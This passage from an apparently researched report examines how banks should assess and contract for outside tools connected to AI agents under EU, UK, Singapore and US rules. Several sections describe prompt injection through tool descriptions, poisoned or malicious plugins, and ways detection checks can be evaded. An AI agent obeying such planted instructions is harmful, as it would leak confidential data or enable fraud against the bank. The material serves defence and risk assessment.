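An agent's tools will usually fall under DORA, but the guidelines matter when the agent belongs to the supplier. Suppose the bank stops running its own invoice agent and pays an accounting firm to process the invoices. The bank is now buying a bookkeeping service, which the accounting firm may provide using an agent with a dozen outside tools. If that service supports a critical or important function, the bank should record the technology subcontractors that effectively underpin it.

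Morrison Foerster expects firms to have trouble with the growing number of services that combine technology with other work. For example, a bank that hires an accounting firm to do its bookkeeping would have to decide whether the technology in the service is substantial enough for DORA to apply. The answer could change if the accounting firm replaced its clerks with an AI agent, even though the bank would still receive the same processed invoices.

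### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK combines binding rules with detailed explanations of what supervisors expect. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. Both have outsourcing rules. The PRA also explains what it expects for outsourcing and other third-party arrangements in its 2021 supervisory statement SS2/21.

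The UK's operational resilience rules require each firm they cover to identify the important business services it provides to customers, set the maximum disruption it could tolerate for each, and map the people, systems and suppliers behind it. Since 31 March 2025, firms must be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible circumstances, whether the disruption starts inside the firm or at a supplier.

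This is a good way to find the suppliers whose failure would stop payments, but it is less helpful with a tool that steals data without disrupting anything. The postmark-mcp package never interrupted anyone's email, so it would not have breached a limit on downtime. For data theft of this kind, a UK firm has to rely on its other duties, such as those on outsourcing, security and data protection.

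The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issues legally binding notices and non-binding guidelines. It considers how well a firm follows the guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk. Since December 2024, a notice on outsourcing has required banks to assess service providers, protect customer information and keep a register of outsourced services. Guidelines on outsourcing and technology risk add detail. A small lookup tool might not count as outsourcing, in which case the technology risk guidelines would be more relevant.

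| Place | Main texts for firms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2023 interagency guidance | Guidance |
| EU | DORA, for technology suppliers | Law |
| EU | EBA guidelines of September 2026, for other suppliers | Guidance that supervisors must follow or explain |
| UK | PRA and FCA rules on outsourcing and operational resilience | Binding rules |
| UK | PRA statement SS2/21 | Supervisory expectations |
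| Singapore | MAS notice on banks' outsourcing | Binding |
| Singapore | MAS guidelines on outsourcing and technology risk | Guidance |

### The US exclusion of generative and agentic AI

US regulators also have guidance on model risk, which might seem the natural place to cover AI agents. Model risk is the potential for harm when a bank relies on a model that is wrong, such as a formula that misjudges which borrowers will repay, or uses a model badly. Regulators ask banks to test their models, including ones they buy, and to have someone independent challenge the results.

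The three agencies revised this guidance on 17 April 2026. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and says that failure to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because these models are, in the OCC's words, "novel and rapidly evolving".

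The exclusion removes the agent's model from the model-risk guidance, but the 2023 guidance on third parties still applies to the companies that supply the model and its tools. Examiners can ask the bank how it chose the lookup service and what access the service has. They have no agreed standard for testing the agent itself, including whether it will obey instructions hidden in the service's replies.

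*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, argues that the agencies should not have removed one framework without supplying another, because examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor agents, and banks would have to guess what answer is good enough. It accepts that the old approach did not suit large language models and was slowing careful use of them.

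In April the OCC (2026) wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", asking the public about model risk and particularly about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request would not create any duties. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported in May that the agencies still planned to issue it and that the replies might shape what supervisors expect later.

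### Examiners' questions about agents

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 12 June that banks' use of AI had become part of routine examinations. According to CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, a blog post by a company that sells model-risk software, examiners ask whether an AI system can reach data outside its permitted scope and whether the bank can shut the system down. They also ask whether AI suppliers and their subcontractors meet the standards the bank itself must meet.

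Those are good questions to ask about an agent with outside tools. The invoice agent's access to confidential contracts and Drift's stolen tokens are both problems with the scope of access. Switching off an agent does not cancel its suppliers' tokens, so an examiner who asks about shutting down an agent should also ask about revoking those tokens.

State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, mostly smaller ones, and in September their umbrella group also published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

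The most detailed federal document is *Super Intelligence* (2026), in which the OCC announced a framework for its examiners on 4 November. A recent executive order introduced "super intelligence" as the term for what US law has called artificial intelligence. The term covers quite simple software, so a bank can fall within the framework without using an especially capable model.

In the framework, the OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to the possible consequences of a failure, how much power to act the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it than to its technical sophistication. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, for example, could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By that reasoning, the bank's invoice agent would become considerably riskier once it began to release payments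 without a clerk's approval, even with the same model and tools.

Supplier risk is one of the framework's sixteen components. The framework puts it in a group with testing, record-keeping and internal audit, which is meant to provide evidence that controls keep working. This grouping suits agents well because other organisations run most of the controls on an outside tool, and the bank needs some way to know that those controls still work.

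But the OCC's framework tells examiners what to consider and gives banks no instructions. Banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it creates no supervisory expectations. A bank's compliance team will surely read it anyway, since it shows what the examiner may ask. The framework therefore partly answers American Banker's complaint, but only for banks that the OCC supervises, and those banks must still work out how much testing is enough.

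### Brokers, the UK and Singapore

Other regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to agents. FINRA, the government-supervised body that oversees US brokerage firms, published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. In it, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct a decision. It suggested that firms monitor what agents can access and record what the agents do, but presented these as points to consider rather than new rules.

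The FCA says its existing rules are enough for AI. In January 2026 it opened a review of how AI, including agents that act for customers, could change retail financial services. A firm that connects a third-party tool today is still subject to the ordinary UK rules on suppliers and resilience.

MAS moved closer to specific expectations in November 2025, when it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The proposal expressly covered AI agents and AI that a firm obtains from others. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and apply controls in proportion to the risk. An inventory organised by AI system would complement a register organised by supplier, because it could show which tools are connected to the same agent.

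### What bank trade groups want changed

The fullest account of how the US guidance works in practice comes from the industry that has to follow it. The Consumer Bankers Association published a report in May 2026 with three other groups, which represent community banks, financial technology firms and a standards initiative. The report followed a discussion the groups held with banks, technology companies and current and former regulators. JPMorgan Chase and Anthropic took part, but did not necessarily endorse the conclusions.

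The groups' main complaint is that some examiners treat the guidance as a checklist and apply all of it to every supplier, and that strictness varies by agency, region and examiner. Some banks feel obliged to spend as much effort on low-risk suppliers as on critical ones, which defeats the principle that effort should match risk. Small banks suffer most because they have the fewest staff for the work.

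The groups' explanation is persuasive. Examiners may damage their careers by missing a serious risk, but they face almost no consequences for demanding too much paperwork. More training wouldn't change those incentives. The groups therefore want agencies to reward examiners who correctly decide that a minor supplier needs little review, and to give banks an informal way to raise a disagreement before it becomes an appeal.

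The groups' other major criticism is about when banks check their suppliers. Banks traditionally investigate a supplier thoroughly before signing a contract and then review it occasionally. The groups argue that this worked when banks had a manageable number of suppliers and technology changed slowly, but a bank may now have thousands of suppliers, and AI suppliers update their models continuously. The groups want more emphasis on monitoring and on "circuit breakers", the controls and contract rights that let a bank notice a failing service, isolate it and switch to an alternative.

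The security evidence strongly supports the first half of this argument. A brief trial before approval would have missed Deadbugz, and a catalogue's one-off review could not have prevented a Plugin4Shell swap.

Circuit breakers are probably more useful against outages than against data theft. The groups argue that a bank with monitoring and a tested plan manages risk better than one with extensive documentation on each vendor and no plan. That is probably right for an outage, since the bank can switch providers and resume work. But disconnecting Drift could not retrieve the data that thieves had already copied. The bank still needs to decide carefully, before connecting a tool, whether to let it read confidential material.

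The groups want the agencies to keep the guidance and its level of detail. Banks find the detail useful in negotiations, because they can show a reluctant supplier the passage that calls for a security report. They worry that they would lose this leverage with a shorter version, and one participant cited the removal of generative and agentic AI from the model-risk guidance as the kind of change that could do damage. They also prefer the US approach over DORA and Singapore's guidelines, which some participants consider too prescriptive, especially about subcontractors.

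Banks want examiners to apply the guidance flexibly, but they also want it to be firm when they cite it to suppliers. These aims are in some tension, since a large AI company could reasonably reply that guidance that doesn't bind the bank can hardly bind the company. The groups acknowledge this difficulty when they describe how little bargaining power banks have with the biggest cloud and AI providers. They ask that examiners not criticise a bank for lacking information that no supplier will provide, and suggest that banks be able to report uncooperative suppliers to the agencies.

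The groups also propose a standard set of questions, which they compare to a common application form. A vendor would answer them once, and each bank would ask further questions only about its own use. That could suit the small firms behind many agent tools. They observe that newer vendors often fail to answer due diligence questions because the vendors don't know what banks are required to ask, rather than because they have something to hide.

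All of this comes from people who would benefit from lighter examinations, and the report doesn't count how often examiners overreach. It relies on what participants said in a private discussion, so outsiders can't check particular cases. Its account of suppliers is easier to accept, because banks gain nothing by admitting that they often can't get answers.

The trade groups welcome the agencies' recent moves to focus on material financial risks and criticize procedures less. But Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to drop policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Agents make this a difficult choice because a missing list of connected tools looks like a procedural lapse until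 one of the tools leaks data, and an examiner who raises it then is too late to prevent the leak.

### What the EU's incident figures show

DORA's incident reporting requirement has produced the best data so far on how often suppliers cause major ICT incidents. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the three European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and markets, counted 3,383 major incidents in the first year. About 29%, or nearly 1,000, came from a failure at a third party. System failures were the most common type, at 51%, while cybersecurity incidents made up 10%.

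"Third party" here includes other financial firms and operators of shared infrastructure as well as technology suppliers. The figure also counts reports rather than separate failures. If one company provides the core systems for forty small banks and has an outage, up to forty banks may each have a major incident to report. The ESAs note that a single failure can produce dozens of related incidents in this way. Because a failure of a bank's own server produces only one, third parties are probably responsible for less than 29% of separate failures, although 29% better reflects how many firms they affected.

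In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) gave an apparently lower figure, saying that around one in five cyber incidents affecting euro area banks began with a third-party provider. This figure comes from EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026), which reported on an ECB article, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026).

The 29% and 20% figures don't show that supplier failures fell, because they cover different firms, incidents and periods. The ESAs looked at all major technology incidents in 2025 at every kind of financial firm in the EU. The ECB looked at cyber incidents at euro area banks, and its chart of causes runs to the third quarter of 2026. The two may also define "cyber" differently. The ESAs treat cybersecurity as one type of incident among several, whereas the ECB's category evidently includes accidents, because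 the ECB reported that malicious acts caused only a small share of major cyber incidents.

| | ESAs | ECB |
|---|---|---|
| Share from third parties | 29% | About 20% |
| Incidents counted | Major technology incidents of all types | Cyber incidents |
| Firms | All financial firms under DORA | Euro area banks |

The ESAs' data also have problems typical of a first year of reporting. The ESAs excluded about 15% of notified incidents because they had not received a final report by February 2026. Almost 40% of reports gave no costs, which is hard to believe because staff time counts as a cost, and some firms entered dates in the fields for recovered money. The incident counts are more reliable than the cost figures.

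### Whether the rules work

The ESAs are fairly optimistic about their results. Nearly 60% of major incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, and the ESAs say the low number of cybersecurity incidents "seems" to show that safeguards are working. The EBA's survey of banks supports this view, since the share that had suffered at least one successful attack leading to a major incident fell from 35% to 28%.

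These figures are consistent with the rules working, but they don't prove it, because most of the sector has no comparable count from before DORA and there is no group of similar firms without the rules. A low count can also mean that incidents went unnoticed. A bank that had installed postmark-mcp might have leaked email for weeks without detecting an incident to report.

Incidents involving small agent tools are especially likely to be missing from these reports. Firms have to report an incident as major only if it badly affects systems that support critical or important functions, and a theft of sales contacts like the one at Klue might well fall below that threshold. The published categories also don't separate AI tools from other software, so they can't be used to count the incidents that involved an agent.

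The ECB's latest annual review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of the banks it supervises, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). The deficiencies cover technology risk in general, so 92% is not the share of banks that manage suppliers badly. Still, after nearly two years of binding law, most banks had not reached the standard their supervisor wants.

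In a letter of 7 July 2026 about the threat from advanced AI, the ECB told bank chief executives to verify that their third-party risk management was fit for the current situation and to draw up an action plan with resources and deadlines, according to Capco's *The ECB and ESRB’s wake-up call*. To do this properly, a bank will have to find out which outside tools its employees have already connected to their AI assistants, including those that never went through its purchasing department.

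## Checking a tool before connecting it

### Finding the tools already in use

A bank can't check a tool it doesn't know about, so due diligence starts with an inventory. Many agent tools won't appear in purchasing records. The bank can find more of them in the settings of its AI assistants, the configuration files on developers' computers, and the lists that services such as Salesforce keep of outside applications with access to the bank's accounts.

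People tend to add tools when they can. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its coding agent Harness as open-source software in the summer of 2026. By early November, about 60% of active users had created or installed at least one plugin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). Bank clerks would probably add fewer plugins than programmers trying out a new coding agent, but a bank whose developers use such an agent should expect to find some. Harness users can also install plugins from third-party indexes through an experimental feature, according to 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026). The inventory should therefore include the catalogues that staff install from.

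*Control 2.7*, part of an unofficial framework for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's software, suggests recording each connector's publisher type, responsible employee, data types and risk tier. For the most important agents, it also calls for a map of where data goes when an agent uses several outside tools. The map may show unexpected destinations. The security company PromptArmor reviewed all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and reported that 189 appear to send requests to a second AI service (*2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*).

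An assistant's settings can mislead whoever compiles the list. When a provider changes the address behind its listing in Claude's directory, existing connections keep working but appear as "Custom", according to Anthropic, which is also the label for connectors it has never reviewed. If an employee then adds the connector again from the directory, the bank has two connections to the same service and has to remove both to disconnect it.

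### Ranking the invoice agent's three connections

The bank then ranks its tools so that it can spend most of its effort on the riskiest. US regulators' published criteria include how critical the activity is, what data the system can reach and how much power to act the bank has given it. For the invoice agent, they give this picture:

| Connection | Importance of the activity | Data it can reach | Power to act |
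|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | High, because invoices arrive through it | All mail in the accounts mailbox | Can send email |
| Document store | High, because the agent checks invoices against its contracts | Confidential contracts and purchase orders | None, if access is read-only |
| Company lookup | High, because the result helps decide whether to pay | The names and numbers the agent looks up | None directly |

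A false answer from the lookup service could help a fraudster get paid, even though the service costs little or nothing and its direct access to data looks harmless. Its description and replies could also influence what the agent emails and to whom. The queries themselves reveal to a small outside firm which companies the bank is dealing with.

The mailbox still comes first, since strangers can write to it and the agent can send from it. The lookup service should probably come second, ahead of the document store, because the bank knows almost nothing about the lookup firm. The document store holds the more confidential data, but the bank is likely to have a contract with the store's supplier and some experience of how that supplier behaves.

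*Control 2.7* instead rates connectors by publisher, treating Microsoft's own as low risk, certified connectors from other companies as medium, and those from independent publishers as high. This would correctly flag the lookup service, but it would rate a Microsoft mailbox connector as low risk even though any outsider can send the agent text by email. The framework partly corrects for this by requiring more checks when many people share an agent or when customers depend on it. A publisher's reputation is useful evidence about whether a tool is malicious, but it is little help in judging the harm a non-malicious tool can do.

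### What a lone developer can show

For the most important agents, *Control 2.7* requires each outside supplier to have a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over several months. Large software suppliers usually have one, but a developer who publishes a free tool in their spare time almost certainly doesn't, and may not answer a questionnaire either.

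| What the bank asks | Established supplier | Tool published by one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it financially sound? | Accounts and credit reports | Usually no information |
| Has anyone audited its security? | Audit reports and test summaries | Rarely, though the code may be public |
| Has it had incidents? | Disclosures, press reports and other customers | Public bug reports and databases such as OSV |
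| Who is behind it? | A registered company | An account name, perhaps linked to a web domain |
| Whom does it depend on? | A list of subcontractors | Software packages named in the code, and often an unnamed host |
| Who can change it? | Staff who follow an audited procedure | Anyone who controls the developer's accounts |

The last question matters most for plugins that run on the user's machine. The business software company Red Hat (2026) warns that anyone who installs a plugin for Claude Code is trusting the developer's entire release process with the same access the user has. One compromised step in that process can affect every machine that installs or updates the plugin.

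A clean incident history is weaker evidence of safety for a small tool than for a large supplier. A company with thousands of customers would have trouble hiding a serious breach, but a tool with twenty users may have no reported incidents because nobody has looked. However, many small tools have public source code, so banks can read all of it, which they can seldom do with a large supplier's code.

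That advantage doesn't extend to every tool. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 3,007 of the 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry (16%) offered a remote address but no downloadable package or link to source code. Checking is also harder for the 1,210 servers that required a secret, such as an API key, before anyone could connect. Even when the operator of a remote server publishes code, an outsider generally can't confirm that the server is running it.

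### What surveys of public tools have found

Surveys give a bank some idea of how suspicious to be of a tool before checking it, but they mix vulnerable tools, which have a weakness an outsider could exploit, with malicious tools, whose authors intend harm.

Vulnerable tools are very common. Many have the authorisation and login flaws described earlier. Zhang and colleagues looked for exposure to indirect prompt injection in 177 tools, sampling up to ten from each of 20 servers chosen at random from 86 popular ones. They confirmed that 95 of the tools (54%) were vulnerable. The true share may be higher, because they could not safely test every tool.

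The researchers counted a tool as vulnerable if an outsider's text could reach the model through it and still work as an instruction, whether or not any particular model obeyed. By that definition, the bank's mailbox tool is vulnerable even when it works perfectly. Service providers maintained 12 of the 20 servers, so choosing an official server doesn't avoid the problem. Of the 143 tools whose code the researchers read, 132 did nothing to filter outside text.

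Malicious tools are harder to count. The best-known figure comes from ClawHub, the public skill catalogue for the open-source agent OpenClaw, which was under attack at the time. Early in 2026, security researchers found that 341 of its roughly 2,857 skills, or 12%, were malicious. Some recorded keystrokes on Windows computers, and others installed a program that steals passwords from Macs.

The 12% is a poor guide to other catalogues, or to ClawHub at other times, because it reflects a single campaign against a catalogue with almost no defences. It also counts listings rather than installations. The campaign still shows that a malicious author can easily publish hundreds of tools, so a bank should not treat the number of entries in a catalogue as a sign of quality.

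### Judging a tool from its description

When a bank can't see a tool's code or safely test the tool, it may have only the description to judge by. Zhang and colleagues built MCPSEC to find out how much a description can reveal. The system uses a language model (GPT-5.4 in the main test) and never contacts the tool's server.

The model first reads the tool's name, description and inputs and guesses where its data might come from. An ordinary program assembles these guesses into possible routes from an outside source to the agent's context and discards routes that make no sense. The model then rates each remaining route on four points:

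- whether the outsider's text would arrive intact
- how easily an outsider could plant it
- whether the output has room for an instruction, as free text does and a yes-or-no answer doesn't
- whether the tool filters what it returns

If a route looks dangerous, MCPSEC describes how an attack might work so that someone with more access can test it later.

MCPSEC found 94 of the 95 tools that the researchers had confirmed as vulnerable, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. But it flagged 143 of the 177 tools, and flagging that many at random would have caught about 77 of the 95. A simpler method, in which the same model read the descriptions and then reviewed its own answer, flagged 45 fewer tools (98) and found 13 fewer of the vulnerable ones (81).

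The researchers read the code of the 143 flagged tools and judged the predicted attack implausible for 35 of them, usually because the tool returned only an identifier or a count, or rewrote the text before returning it. The study gives no false-alarm rate because the 82 tools without a confirmed vulnerability may include vulnerable ones that nobody could test.

MCPSEC's bias towards too many warnings is right for a bank with a dozen tools, because extra warnings are a minor nuisance and a missed vulnerability could be expensive. Its detailed approach also finds risks that a quick reading would miss. For example, the simpler method classed tools for merging code changes as trusted, but MCPSEC accounted for other users writing the titles of those changes. The company names that a lookup tool returns are a similar weak point.

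The method depends on the description being honest, and the researchers excluded malicious servers from their test. The bank can therefore use the method to learn how an outsider might misuse the lookup service, but not whether the lookup firm is itself an attacker.

### Comparing the description with the code

If the code is available, the bank can check whether the description matches it. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) describes a check in which a model summarises a tool's code and then compares the summary with the description. An instruction in the description to copy files stands out if nothing in the code copies files.

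The test set had 503 tools, 377 with poisoned descriptions and 126 that were harmless. With the best of five models, Qwen3-14B, the method classified 93.8% correctly. It missed 3.5% of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones. Methods that read only the description did much worse. One detector missed 60.7% of the poisoned tools, while a model simply asked to look for injections flagged nearly everything, including 91.3% of the harmless tools.

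How well the method works depends heavily on the model. With the older Vicuna-7B, it missed 98.1% of the poisoned tools, partly because some tools were too long for the model to read. In a couple of cases, a poisoned description also disrupted Qwen3-14B during the check, so it returned no verdict. A firm that uses a language model as a checker should treat a missing verdict as a failed check.

Three-quarters of the tools in this test were poisoned, which is far more than a bank would normally meet. That changes what a warning means. If r is the share of tools that are poisoned, d the share of poisoned tools the method catches and f the share of harmless tools it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged tools that really are poisoned is

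rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

With d at 96.5% and f at 12.7%, the results are as follows:

| Poisoned tools in the catalogue | Flagged tools that are poisoned | Passed tools that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, as in the test | 96% | 11% |
| 12%, the malicious share at ClawHub | 51% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.04% |

In a catalogue where one tool in a hundred is poisoned, about 13 of every 14 warnings would be false. Staff who see that many false warnings may start to ignore them. A pass would be quite reassuring, though, because it would cut the chance that the tool is poisoned from 1% to about 0.04%.

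These figures hold only for attacks like those in the test. Song and colleagues put known attack texts into descriptions and left the code harmless. They did not test misleading comments in the code, which an attacker who expected the check could add, or malicious code behind an honest description, which was the problem with postmark-mcp. A tool that openly described its harmful behaviour would also pass, because the description would match the code.

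### What the directories check

Many firms will rely on a directory to do some of this work for them. The main ones differ considerably in what they promise.

| Catalogue | Who can publish | Checks before listing | Changes after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's directory | Organisations on a business plan | An automatic scan, plus a test of each tool for the "Verified" label | Anthropic reviews listings, but developers can change tools at any time |
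| OpenAI's directory | People and businesses whose identity OpenAI has checked | Automated scans or manual review | New tool descriptions wait for automated checks, but server changes take effect at once |
| Official MCP registry | Anyone who proves control of the name they publish under | Few or none for security | Maintainers can remove malware and spam |
| One open-source plugin collection from Microsoft | Contributors who propose a plugin | Scans for exposed passwords, vulnerable packages and risky code | Not stated |

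Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions, interfere with other tools or direct Claude to an outside source for instructions on how to behave. Every submission gets an automatic scan, and by default those that pass appear with a "Community" label. Anthropic may then choose listings that seem especially useful to Claude's users for a closer review, in which people test each tool. Because this choice is based on usefulness rather than risk, a specialised lookup service with few users could remain a Community connector indefinitely, even if a bank depended heavily on it.

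Even for the higher label, Anthropic warns that verification "isn't a security audit", and the developer can change the tools afterwards. But in its general description of the directory, Anthropic says that it reviews Verified connectors for security as well as reliability and compatibility. A bank should rely on the narrower statement, because it explains what the reviewers do.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on identity. Its *Plugin guidelines* require verified publishers and exclude plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to someone else's service. The ban on unofficial connectors would have given reviewers grounds to reject an impostor like postmark-mcp. Verifying publishers can't show that they are honest, but it makes it harder for a dishonest one to return under a new name.

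OpenAI also stores the tool descriptions it has reviewed. If a developer changes one, users keep the old description until the new one passes automated checks, according to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*. This is a good defence against servers like Deadbugz, whose descriptions became malicious after a few calls. It doesn't cover the server's code or results, which can change immediately, so it would not catch a change like the one in postmark-mcp.

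The official MCP registry comes with no comparable promise. The MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and allows servers with security vulnerabilities to stay listed. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, publishers prove ownership of their names through GitHub or a web domain, but the registry leaves code scanning to others. Socket, a software security company, reports that the designers put broad security assurances outside the project's scope and deferred measures such as scanning for tool poisoning. When the maintainers remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted, but other catalogues that copied the entry have to remove it themselves.

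Microsoft scans its open-source collection for conventional software faults. The scans would help catch a password left in a plugin's code, but the scanning tools were not built to find instructions hidden in a description. A contributor can ask for an exception by giving a reason and naming the person who approved it, which at least leaves a record. These rules apply only to this collection, so a bank can't infer from them how Microsoft reviews products in its commercial stores.

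The Anthropic and OpenAI directories both exclude tools that transfer money, although Anthropic can make exceptions in writing. If the bank let the invoice agent release payments itself, the bank would probably have to connect its own payment tool or an unlisted one, so its most dangerous connection would get no directory review.

### ClawHub and DeepSeek's planned store

The malicious ClawHub skills are a useful test of these policies. The official MCP registry mainly checks that a publisher controls a name. That would hardly have slowed the attacker, who could have opened an ordinary GitHub account. OpenAI's identity checks would have made mass publishing harder, and its automatic scans of skills might have caught known malware. Anthropic's functional test, which most new listings never get, might have exposed programs that ran on first use, but only if the tester watched what else the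 skill did on the computer.

ClawHub has since added automated code analysis, a check by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and a review by its own ClawScan system, and it shows the results of each. ClawScan reads a skill's files but does not run them. The page for one harmless skill, *Deepseek R1 Guide*, also shows results from SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for signs of hidden instructions and data theft.

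These checks should catch many of the cruder attacks, but the results need careful reading. On one listing, the VirusTotal findings were still pending, and ClawScan flagged the skill because it could help users install outside MCP packages whose behaviour the catalogue had not verified. A bank that approved the skill would therefore need separate approval for anything it recommended installing.

DeepSeek will face the same problem on a larger scale. TechNode reports that Harness already had about 35,000 outside plugins in November 2026, over twelve times the number of skills in the ClawHub count. DeepSeek plans an official store, rewards for plugin creators and better plugin security, but TechNode doesn't mention any specific check before plugins are listed. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* tells users to install only reviewed plugins from trusted sources. It doesn't say who should review them,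 so in practice the job falls to the user.

At MCPSEC's price, DeepSeek could run an automated check on all 35,000 plugins for about $58,000. If all of them were harmless, a checker with the 12.7% false-alarm rate that Song and colleagues measured would still wrongly flag about 4,400. The larger expense would be paying people to investigate the warnings, and to do so again as developers release updates.

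A store's review matters more when the agent does little to contain its plugins. In September, 雷峰网's *DeepSeek Harness 的插件体验短板* reported that Harness's strictest security setting was ineffective and that an installed plugin could read the user's API key. DeepSeek may have fixed this since, but if it hasn't, a malicious plugin that the store's review missed could take the key, whatever its stated purpose.

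### Which bank checks still work

Several of a bank's usual checks work well for small tools because they don't depend on the developer's size. Staff can find out who publishes a tool by contacting the company whose name it carries. They can also decide what access the tool needs and how they would manage without it.

Financial checks work less well for a free tool, because it may carry on for years without income, or its developer may lose interest and hand it to a stranger. The bank would learn more by checking who can publish new versions and whether anyone still fixes reported faults. Audit reports have no exact replacement, but the bank can read the code, or pay someone to, and then run the reviewed version on its own computers.

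Docker, whose software packages programs so that they run in isolation, offers a catalogue along these lines, with each MCP server fixed to a reviewed version of its code. When the developer proposes a change, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex examine it and write a report, and people decide whether to accept it. This process suits a small tool that changes often, because no bank could have its staff read every update. But AI reviewers can miss things or be misled, and fixing a version doesn't help with remote servers or, as Plugin4Shell showed, with agents that don't check what they download.

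For a remote tool, the bank can run a trial with invented data on an isolated machine. The trial should include enough calls to catch a server like Deadbugz. It can reveal unexpected connections and changed descriptions, but a server that waits a month or behaves differently for particular customers would still pass.

The bank may be safest without the lookup service. If the national registries allow direct queries, the bank's developers could write a small tool that compares the registered name and address with the invoice and returns only "match" or "no match" to the model. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of restricted output when a task doesn't need free text, because outsiders can't put instructions in it. The bank would have to maintain the tool, and staff would have to look up the mismatches themselves. But the bank wouldn't need to investigate a lookup firm, and no description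 or reply from that firm would enter the agent's context.

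## Contracts, subcontractors and responsibility for failures

If the bank keeps the company-lookup service, it should agree with the supplier in advance what happens when something goes wrong. A contract can give the bank a right to information, oblige the supplier to help after an incident and settle who pays, though it won't stop an intruder. Its value depends on what the supplier can afford. If a false registry record leads the invoice agent to pay a fraudster €400,000, a three-person supplier without insurance might repay very little of it, even if it had promised full compensation.

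### What the contract should cover

Article 30 of DORA sets the minimum clauses for every technology services contract that an EU financial firm signs, and requires more for services that support critical or important functions. The 2023 US guidance covers similar topics, but as points for a bank to consider when it negotiates.

| Topic | DORA, every contract | DORA, added for critical or important functions | 2023 US guidance |
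|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Supplier cooperates with the bank's supervisors | Bank and supervisors can inspect and audit without restriction | Right to audit and to require corrections |
| Incidents | Supplier helps free of charge or at a price set in advance | Supplier reports developments that could seriously affect the service | Prompt notice of incidents |
| Data | Confidentiality, location of data, and its return when the contract ends | Appropriate security measures | Limits on use and disclosure |
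| Subcontractors | Whether the supplier may subcontract critical services, and on what conditions | No separate clause | Notice, consent or prohibition |
| Termination | Termination rights and minimum notice periods | A transition period in which the service continues | Grounds for ending the contract and help with the handover |

Audit rights are particularly useful with a remote tool, because an auditor with access to the operator's systems can check which code the server is running. DORA lets the bank decide how often to audit according to risk, so it doesn't have to send auditors to every small supplier.

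DORA's notice clause covers developments that might affect the supplier's ability to deliver the service at the agreed level. The thieves who took sales records through Klue did not stop Klue's product from working, so a supplier in that position could argue that the clause did not apply. EU data protection law requires a company that handles personal data for the bank to report a breach without undue delay, but a stolen contract or access token may involve no personal data. The bank should add its own clause requiring notice of any suspected theft of its data or tokens within a fixed number of hours. The clause should also require the supplier to give the cause, since Salesloft did not mention stolen tokens when it first asked customers to reconnect Drift.

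DORA's list doesn't clearly require a supplier to disclose that it has rewritten a tool's description, so the bank could ask for notice before the lookup firm changes a description, adds a tool or requests wider permissions. DORA does require that firms be able to end a contract after a material change that affects the arrangement, and a rewritten description could well be such a change.

Even carefully negotiated contracts may leave the bank with the loss from a prompt injection. Suppose text planted in an invoice makes the agent send a confidential contract to a stranger. The mailbox supplier delivered the message as promised, the document store returned a file the agent was allowed to read, and the model provider probably never promised that its model would resist every attack, so none of them has necessarily broken a contract. The bank is more likely to recover the loss from the company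 that built the agent, if that company agreed to enforce a list of approved recipients and its software failed to do so.

### Click-through terms and free tools

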